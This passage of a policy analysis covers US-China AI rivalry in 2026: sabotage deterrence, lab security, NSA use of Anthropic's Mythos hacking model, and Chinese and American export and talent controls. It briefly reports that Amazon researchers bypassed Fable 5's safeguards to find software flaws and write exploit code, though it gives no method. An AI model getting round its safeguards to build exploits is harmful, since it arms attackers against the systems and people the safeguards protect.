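The most serious criticism is that the threat of sabotage could start a war. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in an earlier critique, which Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They also found the threat hard to believe, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Both criticisms can be true, because a threat can be too weak to stop a determined leader and still lead to war if somebody carries it out.

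Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance is aggression and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They add that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether a race or a deterrence regime carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM is to slow AI down. There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that China will delay the American effort by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war:

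0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how much could depend on security. If hardened data centres halved the chance that the United States would back down, the total would fall to about 13%.

### Protecting AI projects to prevent war

Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Mazarr therefore wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to disperse and harden its own so that no pre-emptive strike could succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

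MAIM treats an AI lab like a city under the ABM Treaty, which left both sides' cities exposed to discourage attack. Mazarr treats a lab more like a missile silo, which each side could protect without alarming the other. The silo is the better comparison if AI mainly helps a state defend itself and recover from attack. But if a lab is close to building something that could disarm rival states, protecting it looks more like protecting a first-strike weapon.

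Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single advance would let one state dominate. If he is right, hardening labs makes them less vulnerable to attack without giving the leader decisive power, and MAIM addresses a problem that may never arise. But if recursive self-improvement suddenly turned a short lead into a long one, hardened labs would protect the state that was pulling ahead. Mazarr's plan also asks the United States to conceal parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each state would know less about the other's infrastructure.

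Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its projects and ignores demands for transparency and negotiation, it will give other states "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. The refusal to negotiate might be informative, but the hardening is weak evidence of belligerence. Even a state that wants only safety has good reason to protect its labs when others threaten to sabotage them, including by measures that states have agreed to regard as suspicious.

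## What military partnership signals to rivals

A lab that wants to keep out the best foreign intelligence services needs help from its own government, which may also want to use the lab's model in war. In the United States, much of that help comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects military and intelligence networks and also breaks into foreign ones. When a rival learns that a lab works with the NSA, it can't easily tell whether the work is for protecting networks or breaking into them.

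The table lists the main forms of partnership, from the least threatening to the most.

| Form | What the agency gets from the lab | Why a rival might mind |
|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings | Little or nothing | The warning may accuse the rival of theft |
| Security testing | Early access to the model | The testers learn what it could do in an attack |
| Help with staff vetting | Information about employees | The lab looks more like part of the security services |
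| Use on classified networks | A working model | Outsiders can't see what the military does with it |
| Use in offensive operations | A tool for breaking into foreign systems | The rival may be the target |

Even warning labs can offend rivals. The White House's April 2026 memorandum on distillation offered labs such warnings, and the Chinese embassy called the memorandum's accusation against China "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

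Security testing gives the government early access to AI models. A civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already had voluntary agreements to test models before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An executive order of 2 June added classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a voluntary government review before release (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) quoted someone asking what the government would do with a model it received 30 days early. A rival might ask the same question, because testing whether a model can break into American systems also gives some idea of whether it could break into Chinese ones. That June, a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems during such a test (Constantin, 2026).

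Three days after the order, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs the NSA and other agencies to partner with willing companies to secure their AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, staff vetting and better security for data centres. The memorandum doesn't make this help conditional on military work. But it also directs agencies to give military and intelligence staff the most advanced models "without delay", and promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". A Chinese official who read the whole document might well conclude that the United States is protecting its models to use them against China.

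### The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and a step towards "an AI-first fighting force", and does not mention protecting the companies from spies.

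Some of this work is probably routine. According to the same announcement, more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff had used the department's general AI platform in five months, and it had cut many tasks from months to days. But a foreign observer can't tell how much of the work on classified networks is paperwork and how much is choosing targets. Maven, a system that suggests targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran, used Anthropic's technology until the Pentagon stopped using that technology there, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

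The agreements left out Anthropic, which had insisted that the military not use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that such decisions belonged to the government, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk".

### Mythos at the NSA

Despite the dispute, two sources told the news site Axios in April 2026 that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable hacking model. Anthropic had offered the model to only about 40 organisations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) did not establish how the NSA was using it, but other organisations with access were mostly looking for flaws in their own systems.

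In June, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations, according to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted and set up the model. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits on it, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

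In August, officials told the *New York Times* that the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing American military networks and looking for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One former senior official said giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

Neither Anthropic nor the NSA confirmed the April and June reports. In April Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. In June the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the *Financial Times* report, and Anthropic did not respond to the news site TechCrunch. The three reports make it very likely that the NSA has used Mythos, and fairly likely that it has tested the model against foreign networks or copies of them. They don't show that the NSA has used Mythos to break into a Chinese system.

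A person close to Anthropic defended the arrangement to the *Financial Times* by arguing that the best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack. That may be true of cybersecurity, but it does little to reassure a rival, because it means even a purely defensive programme would involve building weapons.

### How China reacted

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials and technology companies had discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models. Two people familiar with the talks said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws and feared that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. State media and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, had voiced similar concerns in public, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access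 to China's top AI models* (2026).

Some coverage in state media was more restrained. The state news agency Xinhua quoted the Pentagon's phrase "AI-first fighting force" in a report on the May agreements, which Bernama carried as *Pentagon Announces Deals with AI Companies for Classified Networks* (2026). A newspaper run by the Party's *People's Daily* reported Zhou's view that finding software flaws is becoming a strategic capability.

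Zhou made the case in a speech in Beijing on 24 June. As company publicity published as Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业，“旧药方”失灵，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos应对新风险* (2026) sets out the argument, serious software flaws used to be rare and expensive to find. Only a few experts and state teams could find them regularly, which limited how many attacks anyone could make. Mythos can find flaws and build the tools to exploit them, so Zhou called it a "cyber nuclear weapon". Zhou said a country without such a model would face a second "one-way transparency", in which attackers can see into its systems but it can't see them. The first came from foreign hacking groups that hid in Chinese networks for years. Quartz (2026) quotes Zhou as saying that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others".

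Zhou then presented 360's tool, Tulongfeng, as China's equivalent. It had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105. Zhou said it matched Mythos, but also put the gap between the best Chinese and Western models at 20 to 30%, according to The Decoder. 360 tries to close the gap by combining several AI agents with human expertise.

Zhou has a commercial reason to alarm people, since his company, 360, sells security to the Chinese government. His speech is therefore better evidence of what Chinese officials are told than of what they believe. Reuters' anonymous sources are better evidence of officials' beliefs, but they do not show that fear of Mythos changed any budget.

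Zhou described Tulongfeng, the Chinese tool, as a way for China to find and repair flaws in its own systems first, and Anthropic describes the purpose of Project Glasswing in the same way. American officials have as much trouble telling whether Tulongfeng is defensive as Chinese officials have with Mythos. Suppose the NSA knew of 1,000 flaws in software used in both countries, and Tulongfeng found 750 of them. China could repair those 750 in its own systems, but it could also use them to attack American systems. China would still be exposed to the other 250 and would want a better tool.

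### Fear of the model and fear of its protection

According to the reporting, Zhou and the officials feared what Mythos could do and who had it, and did not complain that Anthropic guarded its weights too well.

Chinese networks would be safer if the NSA stopped using Mythos, however well Anthropic guarded the weights. Better protection harms China's defences only by preventing China from stealing the model and using it to find flaws in its own systems. For Mythos Preview, that effect probably lasted only months. 360 announced its tool 11 weeks after Anthropic described the model, and Zhipu's open-weight model seems to have caught up within about five months.

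Anthropic's restrictions on who may use Mythos give rivals more reason to worry than its security around the model's weights. Zhou complained that the United States had used Glasswing to protect its own critical infrastructure, and in response he launched an alliance that gives Chinese companies and infrastructure operators early access to 360's tools. Chinese organisations were shut out of Mythos, while an American spy agency could reportedly use it to look for ways into their systems. A lab that withheld a dangerous model from everyone, including its own government's hackers, would give a rival less reason to worry, even if it protected the weights just as heavily.

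Partnership with the NSA makes the two fears harder to separate. If the agency that helps guard a model also uses it in attacks, a rival may reasonably see the security as protection for a weapon.

### Keeping protection apart from military use

A civilian agency could protect the labs instead. Its staff, whose job would not include hacking foreign networks, could pass on warnings, test defences and help with vetting. But the best information about foreign spies comes from intelligence agencies, so the civilian agency would still depend on them. It could also pass the labs' models to those agencies. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts have access to Mythos through Britain's AI Security Institute.

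What the lab and the government exchange may therefore matter more than which agency is involved. The NSA could send labs warnings and security advice without receiving a model in return. But senior NSA officials argued that going without Mythos would make it far harder to find and repair flaws in Pentagon systems. A rival would also be unable to verify that the NSA had not received a model.

Labs could instead publish limits on military use. Anthropic lost Pentagon business over its two limits, but they would do little to reassure China, because neither would stop the NSA from using Mythos to break into a Chinese power grid. A ban on such attacks would address that fear directly, but an American lab would find it hard to impose one. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. According to the Council on Foreign Relations,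 it also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

An agreement between governments might carry more weight. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the *New York Times* that China refuses to discuss nuclear arms control or missile defence but appears more interested in limits on AI. He attributes this interest to China's awareness of a capability gap that may favour the United States. If he is right, fear of American AI could make China more willing to negotiate as well as more eager to catch up.

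### Whether rivals would believe any promise

Many officials would doubt that any of these arrangements could reassure a rival, because each side assumes that the other's companies serve its military. American officials assume this about China. NSPM-11 states that America's competitors have kept developing AI for military and intelligence purposes, and US agencies judged the Chinese government "likely" to have known about the distillation campaigns. If DeepSeek promised that the Chinese army would never use its models, few in Washington would believe it, especially since anyone can download them.

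A calculation with invented numbers supports this doubt. Suppose China is 95% sure that the American military secretly uses a certain model for attack. If the military did not, the United States would certainly promise that it did not, and if it did, there would still be an 80% chance of the same promise. After hearing the promise, China's estimate would fall only to:

0.95 × 0.80 ÷ (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 94%

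If inspections cut the chance of a successful false promise to 10%, China's estimate of the probability of military use would fall to about 66%. Inspections would help far more than the promise alone, but China would still think military use more likely than not.

This is a good argument for accepting the government's help with security. A lab that turned down the NSA's warnings to avoid alarming China would lose the protection and gain almost no trust. It is a much weaker argument for helping with offensive operations, because a rival cares about how capable a model is and what the military targets with it, as well as whether the military uses it. OpenAI and Google had agreed to put their models on classified networks two months before the Reuters report, but the report's sources described fear of Mythos.

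## American and Chinese controls on AI models in 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both tightened control over who could buy, fund or use their companies' best AI. The order in which they acted provides a rough test of the spiral, independent-drive and deterrence accounts, which make different predictions. Another possibility is imitation, in which one state copies another's policy because it seems effective, without fearing that state.

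| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral | Chinese steps follow American ones, cite them, and ease when they ease | Chinese steps that come first, or continue after an American retreat |
| Independent drive | Chinese steps begin earlier and continue regardless | Chinese plans that change soon after American decisions |
| Deterrence | Theft falls as it becomes more costly | Theft that continues despite higher costs |
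| Imitation | Chinese controls resemble foreign ones, including those of countries China doesn't fear | Controls with no foreign model, or officials alarmed about American intentions |

These were the main steps:

| Date | Who acted | Step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | China | Announces a review of Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus | Led to the April order |
| April | United States | Accuses China-based entities of large-scale distillation | Joint advisory in September |
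| 27 April | China | Orders Meta and Manus to undo the sale | Manus announced its return to independence in August |
| Early June | China | Issues rules on overseas deals | Tighter control of deals involving Chinese technology |
| 12 June | United States | Bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June |
| June to July | China | Discusses limiting foreign access to its top models | Partly taken up in October |
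| 10 July | Alibaba | Bans its staff from using Claude Code | A company rule |
| 16 October | China | Proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft, but exporters must already register |
| 22 October | United States | Proposes wider limits on investment in Chinese AI | Draft, open for comment until 7 December |

### Manus and the early June rules

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that can code an app or prepare a budget on its own. The company began in China, moved to Singapore in June 2025 and agreed that December to be bought by Meta for about $2 billion. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*, China's Ministry of Commerce announced its assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties to withdraw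 from the deal.

The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The agency relied on a foreign investment security review, a tool that Beijing had never publicly used before, as Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* points out. It could have used competition law or export controls instead. The law firm O’Melveny notes that the order named the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, as if to reach the Chinese business behind the Singapore company.

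Other Chinese steps also came before the American order of 12 June. According to The Straits Times, a group of Chinese legal experts met in May to discuss how to regulate open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The experts proposed that developers of basic tools should only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or offer them only inside China. In early June the authorities tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. During the year they also investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

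### The American order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the government's security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested weaker models on the same tasks and that several could do as well, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese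 company Moonshot. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but if its tests were sound, a Chinese company already had the ability that the order kept from China.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but stopped harmless requests more often.

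The order was a poor example of an American measure aimed at China, because it applied equally to citizens of Britain and Japan, and Anthropic already refused to offer its models in China. Ending the controls only partly restored access. The public could use Fable 5 again, but in early July Mythos 5, the less restricted version, was still available only to selected American organisations.

### The talks and Alibaba's ban

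On 8 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The American controls had ended by then, but they had been in force for 18 days of that month, so at least some of the talks probably took place while they applied. The report doesn't establish whether the first meeting came before or after 12 June.

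The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, which covered closed models and more open ones. One source said officials had discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under China's national security law and limiting who could fund AI start-ups. Two sources said the scope was still undecided and might include only future models. Two sources also said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos.

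Later that month the *Financial Times* reported a more specific plan, which OODA Loop summarised in *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Officials were considering limits on sending key training data abroad and on letting foreigners download model weights. Foreign customers could still use the models as a service.

Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July, after a developer found code in it that tried to detect whether a user was in China or had links to a Chinese AI lab. Anthropic said it had added the code in March to combat distillation and would remove it, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

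Alibaba's ban is the closest example in this sequence of a security measure at an American lab provoking a Chinese response. A defensive check that ran on the user's own computer looked to the user like spying. But Alibaba was protecting itself by banning foreign software from its offices, and the ban doesn't show that the company or the Chinese government put more effort into AI.

### The October drafts

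On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The AI items include the automatic generation of malicious code and AI-assisted searches for software flaws, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

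EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes the draft's criteria for large models, which include training that used 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, and a global top-ten ranking in certain assessments that the draft does not name. The strictest controls would ban companies from exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data" and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure.

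The draft restricts much less than the July reports suggested. Companies could still sell access to their models over the internet, and open-source releases would get automatic licences. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration and gained the right to release and license models abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the approach reflects a wish to keep research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

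Six days after the Chinese draft, the US Treasury proposed wider limits on American investment in Chinese AI. It would ban some deals that investors now only have to report. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury was carrying out a law Congress had already passed in its 2026 defence bill. The timing is therefore not evidence that Washington was responding to Beijing. A Chinese step that closely follows an American one may also have been in preparation for months.

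### What the timing shows

The sequence best fits the independent-drive account. The Manus review, the April order, the May meeting and the early June rules all came before the American order of 12 June. China also proposed export controls more than three months after that order ended.

The October revision also came roughly on schedule. China has kept its export catalogue since 2001. The July 2025 version replaced one from December 2023, 19 months earlier (CSET, 2025), and the October draft came 15 months after the July version. A ministry spokesperson called the revision a regular part of managing technology trade and said it targeted no particular country.

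Chinese steps that were independent of the June order may still have been responses to the United States. Beijing blocked the Manus sale to stop an American company from acquiring Chinese-developed technology, a motive that is hard to separate from the rivalry between the two countries. Whether a step looks like a response also depends on where the sequence starts. A Chinese official might start with the American chip controls of 2022 and see every Chinese step since then as a response, while an American official might start with the distillation that US agencies date to late 2024 and see the American measures as the response.

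Coincidence can also look like a spiral. China took five of the steps in the table in about ten months, or one every two months. If such steps came at random, the chance of at least one in any given month would be:

1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

Even if Chinese officials ignored Washington entirely, there would be about a 78% chance of a Chinese step within a month after at least one of three American steps spread through the year. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence of a spiral.

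### Whether Beijing was responding to Washington

China usually says when a measure is retaliatory. On 22 June it restricted exports to ten American entities and took government procurement measures against 46 American companies. The Ministry of Commerce described the export restrictions as a response to additions to an American list of "Chinese military companies" (MOFCOM, 2026). CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) reports that on 5 August China announced five countermeasures, including tighter controls on drone-related exports to the United States, in response to American restrictions on Chinese products and companies.

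These responses can be fast. In September 2025, the United States extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms it had already listed. China announced new controls ten days later (Cui, in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*).

China's controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, are legally separate from its technology catalogue. Sinica Podcast's *Trivium Weekly Recap* explains that China has retaliated through the dual-use controls, while the catalogue has operated much more quietly. The October draft belongs to the catalogue, so Beijing probably did not mean it as punishment for the June order.

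A government might protect its technology out of fear without saying so. The best evidence that this happened is the Reuters sources' account of officials' worry about Mythos. The October draft makes their account more credible, because the ministry they named did propose controls on advanced models. The draft doesn't confirm what they said about motives. It also leaves open whether theft will become a national security offence, since an export catalogue could not decide that.

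Even if fear of Mythos drove the talks, the June order may not have caused that fear. Anthropic had already described Mythos Preview in April, and officials concerned about what Washington could do with such a model had reason to be, whether or not foreigners could use it. Lifting the order on 30 June would not have reassured them, because the American government could still use Mythos.

That makes the prediction about easing hard to test. Eighteen days was also too short for the Chinese government to prepare, carry out and withdraw a response. The October draft was milder than the ideas officials had discussed in July, but Chinese lawyers who took part in the consultations credited companies' objections for some of the changes. In September, the United States and China had set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI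 exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Better relations could have contributed to the milder draft, though nobody has shown that they did.

The American steps in the table were restrictions on customers and investors or accusations of distillation against Chinese entities. None of them made a lab's weights harder to steal, so even a clear spiral of escalation in 2026 would be only indirect evidence that better security at AI labs provokes China.

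### Whether theft fell

The events of 2026 give little support to the deterrence model, but they hardly tested it. There is no public count of attempts to steal model weights, and a fall in known cases could mean that thieves had become better at hiding.

Moonshot's alleged use of Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 provides a little more evidence. Fable 5 was available for only three days in June and then again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out in July. If the agencies behind the September advisory are right, Moonshot had at most a few weeks to collect the data and use it. But the agencies could be mistaken, since the dates they gave for some of DeepSeek's models don't fit either.

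Switching the model off prevented anyone from distilling it, but also cut off paying customers. A fair test of deterrence would need a measure that made copying more expensive while leaving the service running, and a reliable estimate of how much copying happened before and after.

### Imitation

Some of the Chinese discussion seems to reflect imitation more than fear. A study by Chinese researchers identified 63 technologies for possible control and argued that China's system for protecting technology lagged behind those of the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) described the study on 7 June, five days before the American order. China has no reason to fear German export controls on AI, so fear doesn't explain why the researchers would treat Germany as a model.

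Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, made a similar comparison in October in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), pointing out that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and South Korea all control technology exports. Cui also complained that "certain countries" were restricting Chinese research and forcing technology transfer, and said the catalogue could stop others from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. An official could easily hold both views and copy a foreign policy partly because other countries were using it against China.

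China also plans to restrict investment, as the United States already does in the other direction. daily.dev's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* summarises reports that leading Chinese AI start-ups would need government approval before accepting American money. The reports appeared within a day of an American crackdown on distillation, too soon for the plan to have been a response to it.

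The details of the October draft only partly match American policy. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appears in the AI diffusion framework, a set of American export rules from January 2025 that covered the weights of advanced closed models. But the state-affiliated account that announced DeepSeek's clearance cited that framework as a path China had not taken. Unlike the June order, which barred foreigners from using a model as a service, the draft would let companies keep selling that service.

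Some of the resemblance may arise because both governments face the same problem, rather than because they copy or fear each other. Both countries now have models that can find software flaws, and both governments have reason to limit who gets them. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by The News International, said that China would have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous, and compared China's position to Washington's in the preceding months. According to Compliance Week, both governments can now control a model's release, although China does so through a filing system.

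Each explanation implies a different American policy. If China acts out of fear, it might relax its controls in response to American promises and limits on how the United States uses its models. If China is copying American controls, Washington's relaxing them would influence Beijing only by suggesting that they had not worked. China might also copy better examples, such as a published security standard that applies equally to domestic and foreign intruders. If both states are responding to the same dangerous capabilities, their controls will probably tighten as models improve, even if relations between them are good.

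The evidence so far doesn't rule out any of the three explanations. Copying probably explains the general form of the export and investment controls, and shared concern about hacking probably explains the items on malicious code. Fear of American power is most plausible as an explanation for the talks in June and July, but that judgement depends on two anonymous accounts of officials' worries.

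## Limits on AI researchers' travel and contacts

Export controls on models don't stop researchers from taking their knowledge of methods abroad. In 2026 China tightened control over which of its AI specialists could go abroad, and the United States made it harder for foreign specialists to enter the country or work on its most advanced models.

### China's travel approvals and exit rules

In May 2026 Chinese agencies began requiring leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. The specialists include founders, researchers and executives. Officials select them for their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer.

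Beijing has for years restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, some of which hold senior staff's passports. Some AI engineers at private firms already had to report their trips, and in 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. The requirement that people at private firms get permission to travel is new.

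Published rules followed on 31 July and took effect on 15 September. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to bar citizens from leaving the country for breaking export control or technology trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum period for a ban. Officials must explain a ban in writing unless doing so could affect national security, so an engineer might learn of one only at the airport.

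Experts disagree about when Article 4 allows exit bans. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, thinks it gives officials a clear legal basis to impose them on anyone who may threaten national security, even if that person has not breached export controls. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) think that a person must first have broken a rule, and that an occupation or employer alone is not enough. The article's wording supports the lawyers' reading. If they are right, the approvals that Bloomberg described rest on a separate practice that the government has not published.

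The distinction may do little to reassure engineers. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

In late September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 吳 (2026) summarises the report in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* and notes that Beijing has not confirmed the details. Officials reportedly wanted to prevent leaks through relatives, though outside observers suspected they also wanted to stop whole families from fleeing. Article 4 does not mention relatives who have broken no rule.

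China's new rules on overseas investment, in force since 1 July, also restrict sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. A company that wanted to move abroad, as Manus did, would now find it harder to take its engineers along.

### American limits on foreign researchers

American restrictions mostly affect people entering the country. A 2020 proclamation suspended entry for certain Chinese students and researchers, and the current Trump administration has sharply raised the fee for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire foreign specialists. The Princeton sociologist Yu Xie told CNN that Chinese universities see the changes in the United States as "a gift from Trump" that will help them recruit.

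The June order on Anthropic's models went further because it also applied to foreigners already working at the company. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at all American labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of that month's executive order, according to reporting cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The order on Anthropic's models has ended, but the government could impose the same restriction on another model.

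Some senators want to keep Chinese nationals out of the Energy Department's national laboratories, whose research ranges from AI to nuclear security. Tom Cotton and Mike Lee introduced the GATE Act in March 2025 to restrict access for nationals of adversary countries. In June 2026 they wrote to the energy secretary with figures for the 2025 fiscal year, which IANS's *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026) reports:

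| Chinese nationals at the national laboratories | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Short-term visits | 1,900 |
| Long-term research assignments | 1,300 |
| Formal employment positions | 2,100 |
| Uses of shared research facilities, in person or remotely | More than 5,000 |

These figures show how much access Chinese nationals had, but not how many of them stole anything or how much of the work was sensitive. The senators' argument rests on China's National Intelligence Law, which they say requires citizens to help the intelligence services when asked. If it does, even a loyal and honest researcher could become a risk.

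Earlier attempts to find such researchers went badly. Under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) reports that some academics fear a repeat now that the Pentagon plans to use AI to check the professors it funds. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that screens people for security clearances, thinks such tools help find patterns but that human analysts have to judge context and intent.

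### Vetting by access

In the *Just Security* article, Khawam and Schnabel propose checking employees according to the harm they could do instead of excluding them by nationality. American law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Defence contractors and chip companies manage this with "technology control plans", which set out who may see what. Khawam and Schnabel want AI labs to adopt similar plans, with three levels of vetting:

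| What the employee can do | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Checks of legal status and official lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for weapons or hacking skills | A review of contacts with countries of concern |
| Move raw model weights or disable safeguards | Stricter scrutiny, including a detailed questionnaire and continuous monitoring |

Labs would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that is not in any stored file.

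Suppose 600 of a lab's 3,000 employees are foreign, as are 12 of the 60 who can move the model weights. Barring foreigners would remove 600 employees and leave the 48 Americans who can move the weights under no extra scrutiny. Vetting by access would apply the strictest checks to all 60.

The plan has a legal obstacle in California, where most leading labs have their headquarters. State law lets job candidates see certain background reports that employers commission. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation.

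Nationality would still matter, because export rules let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence but have no comparable exception for Chinese citizens. For military technical data, the policy is to refuse licences for them, so labs might have to exclude them from some weapons tests.

The review of contacts could also affect Chinese employees most, since it looks at regular travel to certain countries and continuing ties with people there. These checks are reasonable, and might have helped to identify Linwei Ding, who had business plans in China. But an employee who visits parents in Shanghai every year and speaks at conferences in Beijing would also attract suspicion, and might stop making those trips.

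### Whether the rules mirror each other

The two sets of rules work in opposite directions.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People most affected | Its own leading specialists and reportedly some of their families | Foreign researchers, especially Chinese ones |
| What they find harder | Leaving the country | Entering it, or working with advanced models |
| Policy towards other researchers | Recruits foreigners with visas and grants | Requires no general travel approval for American AI researchers |
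| Main fear | Losing know-how and companies to foreigners | Espionage and theft |

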